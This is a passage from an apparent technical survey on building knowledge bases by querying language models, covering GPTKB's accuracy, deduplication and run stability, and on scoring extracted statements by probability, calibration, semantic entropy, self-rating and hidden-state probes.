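Much of the improvement between the first two versions probably comes from the stronger model. On samples of about 20,000 entities, the web check confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78% of GPT-4o's. In the first GPTKB, 69% of triples were unconfirmed, but the judge rated most of these plausible. Overall, it rated 61% of that version's triples plausible and 7% false, compared with 5% plausible and 19.5% false for v1.5.

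However, the share of triples labeled false depends heavily on the judge. Three judges assessed version 2.0 without seeing any description of the subjects. A Llama model that used fixed search queries labeled 19.9% of the triples false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labeled 1.7% and 1.4% false. The three judges differed much less in the share they labeled true, which ranged from 76% to 84%.

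The 92.8% for version 2.0 has a similar problem, because that judge saw a short description of each subject and the judge of v1.5 did not. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the figure drops to 80.0% without the descriptions. That figure is more comparable to the 75.5% for v1.5, and it suggests a much smaller gain. The higher figure may still be the better estimate of how many triples are true, since a judge can't check a fact about "Munich" without knowing which Munich it concerns. But a language model wrote the descriptions too, so they could mislead the judge.

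*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 triples from v1.5 that the audit could not confirm. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the tail was wrong, and the wrong tail was usually something related. For example, one triple gave William McKinley as the current representative of the wrong Ohio district. Accuracy stayed at about 75% however many steps a subject was from the starting point, so stopping earlier would not have removed the errors.

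Some facts were also recorded in only one direction. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but v1.5 contained both triples for only 16% of its marriage facts. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing triples, it gave the right spouse 9% of the time. Models have similar trouble with reversed questions about Wikipedia facts. A program could fill these gaps by rule, without asking the model again.

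### Duplicates and shared names

Merging duplicates after the extraction doesn't recover the cost of asking about the same thing several times, and it can't separate two things that share a name. The first GPTKB had separate entries for "Elbe", "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River", with slightly different lengths for the river. Merging can also create errors. In v1.5, the program combined "founder" with "founder of", so some companies were listed as having founded their own founders.

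Version 2.0 gives each entity an identifier, a name and a one-sentence description. Suppose the knowledge base already contains Munich, the capital of Bavaria, and the model produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. It gives GPT-5-mini their descriptions and the new triple, and GPT-5-mini chooses a match, rejects all five or leaves the match undecided. Amalric is an actor, so the triple suggests that this Munich is a film. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the film.

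Next, the program compares this description with those of all entities that have exactly the same name. This step is needed for very common names because the right match may not be among the first five candidates. For example, the knowledge base contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law". In a trial without this step, 22% of the entities that the researchers checked after a merge still had duplicates elsewhere.

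Processing names in parallel can also create duplicate entities. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" are both new and the program processes them at the same time, it can't match one to the other and creates an entity for each. Version 2.0 therefore handles similar new names one at a time until a name is well established.

Disambiguation reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The database listed 365 eurozone members when the program identified entities by name alone and 30 after disambiguation, compared with the true number of 21. In manual checks, 98% of merges between identical names were correct, as were 91% of merges between different names. All 100 sampled pairs of separate entries with the same name referred to different things.

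### Whether the extraction stops and gives the same result twice

The large runs don't show that the process ends by itself. The first two stopped at a fixed depth, and in version 2.0 the model had been queried about roughly one million of the 1.6 million entities. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) studied smaller extractions on ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares. The model was instructed to return nothing for subjects outside the topic. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs finished, usually within about three hours.

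They then varied the settings on the Babylon topic. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of entities the runs share, divided by the number of distinct entities across both. If one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the overlap is 1/4, or 0.25. Close matches also include names worded differently but with nearly the same meaning.

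| What changed | Finished without being stopped | Average entities | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 runs | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting subject | 10 of 10 runs | 1,683 | 0.33 | 58% |
| More randomness | 10 of 10 runs | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Language (translated into English) | 7 of 10 runs | 3,896 | 0.06 | 28% |
| Model | 3 of 6 models | 1,122 | 0.27 | 50% |

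Except for the number that finished, the figures in the last row cover only the models that finished. Changing the starting subject or adding randomness made the results vary almost no more than they did between identical runs. Language mattered far more. The Turkish run found 412 entities and the Russian run 6,016, while the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours. In Italian, the model kept producing longer versions of the same name, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

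Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples when the researchers stopped it, compared with about 12,000 from a normal GPT-4.1-mini run. Some of its subjects were off topic, such as Iraq's central bank. Teuken kept adding syllables to a king's name, and each longer name counted as a new entity.

Giordano and Razniewski's results only partly support their conclusion that repeated runs extract consistent knowledge in varying words. An overlap of 0.33 between two equally long lists means that about half of each list appears in the other, and counting close matches raises this only to 58%. They also examined 20 entities that one run found and another missed. Five were in the other run under a slightly different name, but ten were missing because that run never reached the subject that would have led to them. The runs agreed more on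 popular entities.

One remedy is to repeat the extraction and keep the triples that recur. The ten identical Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 1,160 appeared in all ten runs. Giordano and Razniewski kept the 12,738 that appeared in at least three. This makes the result more stable, but they did not measure accuracy, and a mistake the model makes every time would still be kept.

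### GPTKB Studio

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a web tool, released in November 2026, that lets anyone run this type of extraction. The user chooses a model, topic, starting subject and language, and can limit the number of entities, depth, running time and cost. The tool uses version 2.0's method for duplicates and shows which candidates the model considered for each merge. In the largest reported run, Gemma 4 produced 223,237 triples about Germany in 6.3 days.

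Removing duplicates took about eight times as many model calls per triple and lengthened an English run on Babylon from 42 minutes to almost four and a half hours. It was also less accurate than in version 2.0, with 78% of 61 sampled merges correct. Typical errors merged related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the particular sun god Shamash. A cautious setting raised the accuracy of merges on Babylon from 73% to 87% but left 1,104 entities instead of 662, because more duplicates remained.

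The Studio results also show that it is hard to predict whether a run will finish. With Llama 3.3, German and Italian runs on Babylon finished within three hours, even without deduplication. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished the topic in about an hour in the 2025 study, was still running at the six-hour limit. It is therefore sensible to limit time or cost even with a model that has finished before.

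### What would have to change for common sense

GPTKB gathers mainly encyclopaedic facts. Its prompt includes an instruction to return nothing unless the subject is a named entity, so asking about "oven" should produce an empty list. In v1.5, people make up 19% of the entities, followed by films and companies. GPTKB's accuracy figures therefore don't show how well the method would work for everyday knowledge.

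A commonsense version would need another way to decide which answers to follow. "Oven" might lead to "baking", "baking" to "bread", "bread" to "soft", and "soft" to almost anything. Early GPTKB runs drifted into translations, which suggests that such chains could easily become unmanageable. A researcher could instead choose a list of everyday concepts in advance, or show the model worked examples, the method used to build ATOMIC-10x with GPT-3. Repeated questioning can work within a limited area. An earlier project used it to collect 167,000 sentences of cultural common sense from GPT-3.5.

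It would also help to fix the set of relations in advance. GPTKB lets the model create its own, and version 2.0 ended up with 207,633, including "distanceToDresden", compared with 34 in ConceptNet.

Duplicates would be harder to define for commonsense knowledge than for named entities. A description can separate Munich the city from *Munich* the film, but there is no similar way to decide whether "bake bread" and "make bread in the oven" are the same activity. Merging them loses the detail about the oven, while keeping both makes the collection repetitive. Checking statements against web pages would also work less well, because reporting bias can leave a true statement without a supporting page.

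GPTKB Studio lets users edit the prompt and set the relations in advance. They would still have to replace the step that selects named entities, or the program would not explore "baking" any further.

### BertNet and GPTKB compared

| | BertNet | GPTKB |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | One prompt and five pairs for each relation | One subject |
| Cost | About an hour per relation on one graphics card | $3,500 to $14,136 per large run, or about 3 to 18 cents per thousand triples |
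| Coverage | Everyday concepts, but only for the chosen relations, and with lower accuracy as the collection grows | Millions of people, places and works, but few everyday concepts |
| Typical faults | Pairs that fit the words but not the meaning, such as electricity as an "ingredient" of a lamp | Wrong tails for real subjects, duplicates, wrong merges, facts missing in one direction, runs that do not stop |

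BertNet's approach suits common sense better because it fixes the relation and does not depend on names. However, its results come from very old models, and its formula needs the model's probabilities, which commercial chatbots do not always provide. A project today could combine a fixed list of concepts and relations with a current chatbot, repeat the extraction several times, and compare similar answers as version 2.0 does.

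Generating the triples would probably cost less than checking them. Hao and colleagues paid judges five cents per answer, so three opinions on one triple cost 15 cents. At version 2.0's prices, 15 cents would generate about 800 triples. Human judges can therefore check a sample, but a collection of this size needs an automatic confidence score for each triple.

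## Scoring a statement by the probability the model gives it

A researcher can use a confidence score to filter extracted statements, either by ranking them so that true ones come before false ones or by estimating how likely each one is to be true. The easiest score to get is the probability the language model gives the statement, because the model already computes a probability for any text. This probability ranks statements fairly well but is a poor estimate of how likely they are to be true.

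### Testing a confidence score

Suppose people have labelled ten extracted statements and a program has scored them. The scores here are illustrative.

| Statement | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ovens are used for baking | 0.95 | True |
| Ice melts in the sun | 0.90 | True |
| Cats like swimming | 0.85 | False |
| People sleep at night | 0.80 | True |
| Knives can cut bread | 0.75 | True |
| Umbrellas keep people dry | 0.65 | True |
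| Most people own a boat | 0.55 | False |
| A whisk can beat eggs | 0.40 | True |
| Soap is used for cooking | 0.30 | False |
| Stones float on water | 0.15 | False |

Calibration error measures how far the scores are from the actual share of true statements. The program sorts the N statements into groups B_m with similar scores. It compares each group's average score, conf, with its share of true statements, acc, and weights the gaps by group size:

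calibration error = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Splitting the statements at a score of 0.5 gives two groups. The upper seven have an average score of 0.779, and five of them (0.714) are true. The lower three have an average score of 0.283, and one of them (0.333) is true. The calibration error is the average gap between score and fraction true, weighted by group size, which is 0.7 × 0.064 + 0.3 × 0.050 = 0.06, where zero would be perfect.

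AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Six true and four false statements make 24 true-false pairs. The true statement scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration error, or the reverse. Halving all ten scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but raises the calibration error to 0.285. Giving every statement a score of 0.6 reduces the calibration error to zero, because six of the ten are true, but the scores then don't help in choosing which statements to keep.

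To choose a threshold, the researcher compares precision, the share of kept statements that are true, with the number kept.

| Lowest score kept | Statements kept | True statements kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| No threshold | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Someone who needs at least 80% precision and as many statements as possible would choose 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would give lower precision and fewer statements, because it drops the true statements about knives and umbrellas but keeps the false one about cats. In practice, ten labels are far too few, since five right out of six is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A real project needs hundreds of labels and should measure the final precision on statements it didn't use to choose the threshold.

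### Four scores from the same probabilities

The probability of a whole sentence is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means more probable text. Take a sentence S of n tokens, w_1 to w_n, that expresses a triple with head h, relation r and tail t. Four common scores are:

- Sentence log-likelihood: log P(S) = Σ_i log P(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1})
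- Length-normalised likelihood: log P(S) / n
- Tail probability: log P(t | h, r)
- Pointwise mutual information: log P(t | h, r) − log P(t | r)

Mutual information measures how much more probable the tail is when the head is present than when the head is hidden.

The next table compares a true statement, "A whisk is used for beating eggs", with a false one, "A whisk is used for cleaning". All the numbers are illustrative, and each word counts as one token. The shared opening, "A whisk is used for", has a log-probability of −19.0. With the word "whisk" hidden, "beating eggs" has a log-probability of −11.5 and "cleaning" has −3.4, because many more things are used for cleaning than for beating eggs.

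| Score | Beating eggs (true) | Cleaning (false) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence log-likelihood | −19.0 − 4.5 = −23.5 | −19.0 − 3.6 = −22.6 | False statement |
| Length-normalised likelihood | −23.5 / 7 = −3.36 | −22.6 / 6 = −3.77 | True statement |
| Tail probability (log) | −4.5 | −3.6 | False statement |
| Mutual information | −4.5 + 11.5 = 7.0 | −3.6 + 3.4 = −0.2 | True statement |

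Length normalisation gets this pair right by luck, because the true statement is longer and so averages the low log-probability of the rare word "whisk" over more tokens. If the false statement were "A whisk is used for cleaning the house" and each extra word had a log-probability of −1.5, its average would be −3.20 and it would score higher than the true one. Mutual information gets the pair right for a better reason, since mentioning the whisk makes "beating eggs" about 1,100 times more probable and "cleaning" slightly less probable.

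Calibration error doesn't apply directly to these scores, because none of them estimates the probability that a statement is true. A researcher first has to convert them into such probabilities, for example by using labelled statements to fit a curve that gives the share of true statements at each score. BertNet's consistency score, which averages log-probabilities over many prompts, needs the same conversion.

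### Ranking triples by mutual information

Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, used mutual information to score triples without training on any knowledge base. To turn each triple into a sentence, their program filled in several hand-written patterns for the relation and tried small grammatical changes, such as adding "a" or changing "play" to "playing". It kept the version to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability. For (musician, capable of, play musical instrument), GPT-2 gave "a musician can play a musical instrument" a higher probability than "musician can playing musical instrument".

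BERT-large then scored the triple with a weighted form of mutual information:

score = λ × log P(t | h, r) − log P(t | r)

A λ above 1 gives more weight to how well the tail fits the head. For a tail of several words, such as "pet store", the program blanked out all of them, restored the word to which BERT gave the highest probability, and repeated this until the tail was complete. It then multiplied the probabilities of the restored words. It also calculated the score with head and tail swapped and averaged the two scores.

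On the standard test, the method had to separate 1,200 true triples from 1,200 false ones, made by replacing part of a true triple at random. It divided the scores into a high and a low cluster and classified the high cluster as true, so it needed no labels. It reached an F1 of 78.8. Three models trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples scored 79.4, 89.0 and 89.2, but many of the test triples were rewordings of training triples, which gave these models an advantage.

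Better-formed sentences scored higher on this test. Joining the three parts directly, as in "ferret at location pet store", gave an F1 of 68.8. One fixed pattern per relation gave 72.2, and applying every grammatical change automatically gave 74.4.

The second test used new knowledge, in the form of 3,000 candidate triples that an earlier project had mined from Wikipedia. Two people rated the 100 triples the method ranked highest, from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (generally true). The average was 3.00 ("sometimes true"), compared with 2.50 to 2.61 for the trained models. In this test, joining the parts of each triple without any grammar did almost as well, at 2.95.

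This is evidence that a general language model can handle unfamiliar triples better than a model trained on one knowledge base, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers tried ten values of λ and chose the one whose top 100 triples got the best ratings, so the 3.00 partly reflects that choice. The raters also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.23. Finally, the result covers only the top 3% of the candidates, and, as with BertNet, accuracy would probably be lower for triples further down the ranking.

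Mutual information can rank a triple highly even when the relation is wrong, because a head and tail that often appear together make each other much more probable. The top-ranked triple was one such mistake, (atomic nucleus, is a, atom), and the top 100 also included (negative number, has property, positive) and (the violin, has a, viola).

### Why probable text can be false

Common words raise a sentence's probability whether or not the sentence is true. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a related, older result on word pairs such as "eat" and "fork". Probabilities from a large web collection had a correlation of 0.6 with human plausibility judgements for frequent pairs, and close to zero for rare ones. A filter based on probability is therefore least reliable for unusual concepts, which existing knowledge bases also tend to lack.

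Different wordings of the same answer also compete with each other, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a CommonsenseQA question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. This can leave "whirlpool bath" less probable than the wrong option "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. The second wording was about 50 times less probable, though it's just as good an answer.

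Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as the word "because" alone. This is mutual information with the neutral prompt in place of the relation. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, it scored only 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for length-normalised likelihood. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange even out of context, and dividing by the neutral probability removes much of the penalty for strangeness. In the same way, mutual information can overrate an extracted triple with a garbled tail.

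Competing wordings are less of a problem when the prompt lists the answer options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when they could change an answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. All other texts share the remaining 0.10, which is less than the gap of 0.20, so adding the probability of every synonym of "puddle" to its own could not put it ahead. With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. For models that benefited from having the options in the prompt, scoring by mutual information generally lowered accuracy. Extraction usually has no list of options, so the problem remains there.

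True tails that aren't synonyms also share the probability. An oven is used for baking, roasting and heating food, so the model might give "baking" 0.4 and "roasting" 0.1. The 0.1 doesn't mean that the claim about roasting has a 10% chance of being true.

Every extra token in a statement multiplies its probability by a number no greater than one, so a careful statement such as "Birds can fly, except for penguins and a few others" scores lower than "Birds can fly". Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces this penalty. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it may also correct for rare words, since tokenizers tend to split them into more tokens of roughly similar frequency.

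Reporting bias also makes some true facts improbable as text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviating the Knowledge-Language Inconsistency*, had GPT-2 rank every token in its vocabulary as a continuation of the head and relation. For about 65% of 10,000 ConceptNet triples, including (whale, at location, ocean), the real tail's tokens ranked worse than 2,000th on average. Models trained to recognise true triples also did noticeably worse on these triples. Simple and sometimes ungrammatical sentence patterns probably account for part of the 65%, since people don't write "whale at location ocean". Even so, a strict probability threshold would remove many obvious facts.

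### Related words and impossible events

Recent evidence is mixed on how well probability separates possible events from impossible ones. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 everyday phrases with endings that ranged from probable to nonsensical. For example, a cake could be baking inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models clearly separated the four kinds of ending and also predicted how likely people thought each event was.

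Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the comparison harder by pairing an impossible ending that fits the topic with a possible one that doesn't. For example, a car can't be given a parking ticket by a brake, but it could be given one by an explorer, however odd that would be. Every model tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Size didn't help in the Pythia family, where no model, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, rose above chance at any point in training.

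These results are compatible, because *Shades of Zero* did not compare impossible sentences that fit the topic with possible ones that don't. Probability works well on ordinary examples, where the words that fit the topic usually also make the sentence true. Michaelov and colleagues made the harder comparison, but with only 154 English and 57 Mandarin sentence pairs, all with one type of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living thing can do. Their comparison still matters for extraction, because a model's false statements usually fit the topic, as in the audit of GPTKB v1.5.

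### Asking whether each word belongs

Peng, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Evaluate Confidence Instead of Perplexity for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*, proposed a score that avoids the competition between words. Perplexity is a standard measure that ranks sentences in the same order as length-normalised likelihood, with low values for probable text. They replaced it with the output of ELECTRA, a model that learned to spot substitutions. During ELECTRA's training, a second model replaced some of the words in real sentences, and ELECTRA had to decide for every token whether it was original. The new score averages these decisions:

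confidence(S) = −(1/n) × Σ_i log P(token i is a replacement | S)

A token with a 1% chance of being a replacement adds 4.6 to the sum, and one with a 50% chance adds only 0.7. Each token gets its own yes-or-no probability, so "chilly" and "cold" can both score highly in the same position in a sentence. In a left-to-right model, more probability for one of them leaves less for the other.

The new score identified true ConceptNet triples with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for perplexity from RoBERTa, the best of the older models. The gain on CommonsenseQA was larger, from 45.7% to 51.8%. The new score's advantage was greatest on sentences with rare words, as expected if perplexity favours common ones. But Peng and colleagues didn't compare the score with mutual information, which addresses much the same problem, so their results don't show which of the two is better.

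ELECTRA can score statements but can't write them, so Peng and colleagues suggest generating candidates with another model and ranking them with ELECTRA. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) likewise argues that models built to tell sentences apart are better suited to judging plausibility than models built to generate text. Its method measures how much a sentence's meaning shifts when a program adds commonsense information to it.

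### What instruction training changes

Base models have had only their initial training on text. Developers train most chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This later training largely preserves the ranking of everyday statements but makes the probabilities much worse estimates of how likely the model is to be right.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested whether models give the more plausible of two sentences the higher probability. They used about 2,000 pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", and the base and instruction-trained versions of three models with 7 billion weights each. On pairs like this one, where both events are possible, base Mistral ranked the sentences correctly 82% of the time and instruction-trained Mistral 73%. People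 scored 95%. Instruction training changed the other two models' scores less, and on the easier pairs all three models scored above 90% in both versions. Asking the models directly was less dependable. One prompt brought instruction-trained Mistral to 84%, but none of the prompts worked on the other two models.

Chat training harms calibration much more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Average accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training itself and a little from the chat format. MMLU tests academic knowledge, so the exact numbers may not carry over to common sense.

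A likely cause is what the training rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess never scores lower than admitting doubt. But later training can also improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) did so on several tests, including CommonsenseQA, by using a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

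Temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as a widely used repair, needs no further training of the model. It divides all the token scores by one number, T, before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, which reduces overconfidence. The researcher chooses the T that works best on labelled examples. Temperature scaling never changes which token is most probable, so it can't correct a wrong choice.

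The probability also depends on where the statement appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a given answer was right and measured the probability of the word "true". On average, it was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 7.6 points. When checking extracted statements this way, it is therefore better to put each one in a new user message, which also improved calibration in these tests.

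### When the model does not reveal its probabilities

Some commercial models return only text, not probabilities. One solution is to score their statements with an open model, preferably a base version. The score then reflects the open model's probabilities, which may be a disadvantage if the commercial model contains more commonsense knowledge. However, a mistake that only the commercial model makes is less likely to get a high score.

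Another solution is to ask the model the same question many times and estimate the probability of each meaning, so that different wordings of an answer don't compete. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used a second model to group the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. The confidence score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 14 of 20 answers mean Paris, the score is 0.7.

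Base models were well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it gave its main answer a probability of 70%, lowering that probability slightly would make it better at predicting text, and training tends to find such easy improvements. The explanation applies only if the model can roughly predict its answer before it starts writing. Calibration did break down when models reasoned step by step first, and also after instruction training.

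The commercial models that hide their probabilities are usually instruction-trained, so the method is least reliable for the models for which it is most needed. The experiments also used factual and mathematical questions, which each have one right answer. When several answers are true, as with the uses of an oven, they again split the total. For commonsense knowledge, the shares are better used as another way to rank statements, with the threshold set from human labels.

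## Scoring a statement by repeated answers, self-rating, internal activity or a trained checker

A sentence's probability depends on how people word things as well as on whether the sentence is true. To get a score that depends less on wording, a researcher can ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, ask it to rate the statement, read its internal activity while it processes the statement, or pass the statement to a separate checker. Most tests of these scores used encyclopaedic questions, but a few used everyday knowledge.

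### Repeated answers

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, but uses the shares of all the groups, not just the largest, to measure how much the answers vary. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, two answers belong to the same group if a second model finds that each implies the other. If group k holds a share p_k of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k × log p_k

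The entropy over the meanings of K answers is zero if they all mean the same and log K if they all differ. For example, if a researcher asks a model ten times why people put salt on icy roads, the entropy can range from zero to log 10.

| Answer | Times given | Group |
|---|---|---|
| To melt the ice | 3 | Melting |
| It melts ice | 2 | Melting |
| So that the ice thaws | 2 | Melting |
| For better grip | 1 | Grip |
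| To give tyres more grip | 1 | Grip |
| To keep the dust down | 1 | Dust |

The three groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, out of a possible 2.30. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.70 and make the model look much less certain than it is.

This number describes the question, but filtering requires a score for each statement. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method by sampling 25 answers, labelling each as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards a given claim, and calculating the entropy of the labels. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so the share of supporting answers is more useful for filtering. By that measure, "People put salt on icy roads to melt the ice" would score 0.7.

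Sampling uses the most compute, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. Comparing all 45 pairs of answers in both directions takes another 90 calls to the second model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate that needs less compute, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts the entropy from the model's internal activity without repeated sampling.

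Agreement between answers can also mislead. A model asked ten times what colour makes bulls angry might answer "red" every time. The entropy of its answers would be zero, but the answer would be wrong, because bulls charge at the movement of the cape, whatever its colour. All ten samples come from the same probability distribution, and if the training text repeats a misconception often enough, that distribution concentrates on it and further samples only repeat the error.

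Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all mistakes.

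On errors where the samples varied, semantic entropy reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models. On self-consistent errors, it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. These low scores are almost guaranteed because self-consistent errors are defined as those on which the samples agree, so the number of such errors is the more important finding.

Rewording the question is a harder test than repeating it. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's confidence often changes when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. However, a model could still support a popular misconception under several wordings.

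### Self-rating

A researcher can also show the model a statement, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "True", usually written P(True). This takes one short call per statement but requires access to token probabilities. The model always chooses between the same two words, so a long sentence or a rare word doesn't automatically lower the score.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asks a model whether it agrees with a statement and whether most people would agree. It counts a probability of at least 0.5 as a yes and compares both answers with the human majority. The model's score is the square root of the product of the two results, so a good result on one question can't fully make up for a poor result on the other.

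Self-checks seem to work best on material from the model's training text. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. The largest model judged its own answers correctly 80–84% of the time on questions from training documents, but 53–55% of the time on questions about events after its release, where guessing gives 50%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers kept a question about recent events only if every model had repeatedly failed it.

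Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem. On one set of recent events, it raised the average probability the smallest model assigned to its answers from 28% to 53%, while accuracy fell from 34% to 32%. Most everyday facts appear in training text in some form, so the higher self-check figures may be the better guide for common sense, except for obscure objects and customs.

If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or a category. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) investigated where these ratings come from, mainly with Gemma 3 and trivia questions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues recorded the internal activity at the line break just after an answer with a low rating and copied it to the same position after an answer with a high rating. This lowered the high rating, although the question and answer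 had not changed. Copying activity between two highly rated answers had much less effect.

The researchers also stopped the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote the rating. This changed the ratings no more than a control did. The model had formed its confidence by the time it finished the answer and retrieved it when it wrote the rating.

The ratings draw on more than token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. Even with this extra information, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

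Stated confidence also tends to be too high. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models newly generated yes/no reasoning problems. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% (OpenAI's o1) to 60% (GPT-3.5). People who answered a sample of the problems expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66%. The models overestimated their accuracy more when they were less confident. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10% drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25% in accuracy. These models are now old, and the problems tested reasoning more than recall.

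Human labels can correct overconfidence if higher ratings reliably go with better statements. But how the statements rank may depend on how the researcher asks for the ratings. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models for confidence in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The highest correlation between any two formats was only 0.25.

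Of the models' 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or above. Yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of those questions, which makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two-thirds. Larger models may be more consistent, but a project that relies on stated percentages should first check that asking in a second format ranks the statements similarly.

### Internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called a hidden state. A hidden-state classifier, or probe, uses these numbers to predict whether a statement is true. A simple probe calculates

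P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state at the last token. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that statements labelled true score close to 1 and those labelled false score close to 0. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model per statement. However, the method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which commercial developers rarely provide.

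A few thousand labels can be enough to train a checker. In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, using hidden states from a middle layer. The network predicted with 74% accuracy whether Llama 3 would correctly answer a question from the Natural Questions set, before Llama 3 had written anything. Accuracy rose to about 75% after Llama 3 had answered.

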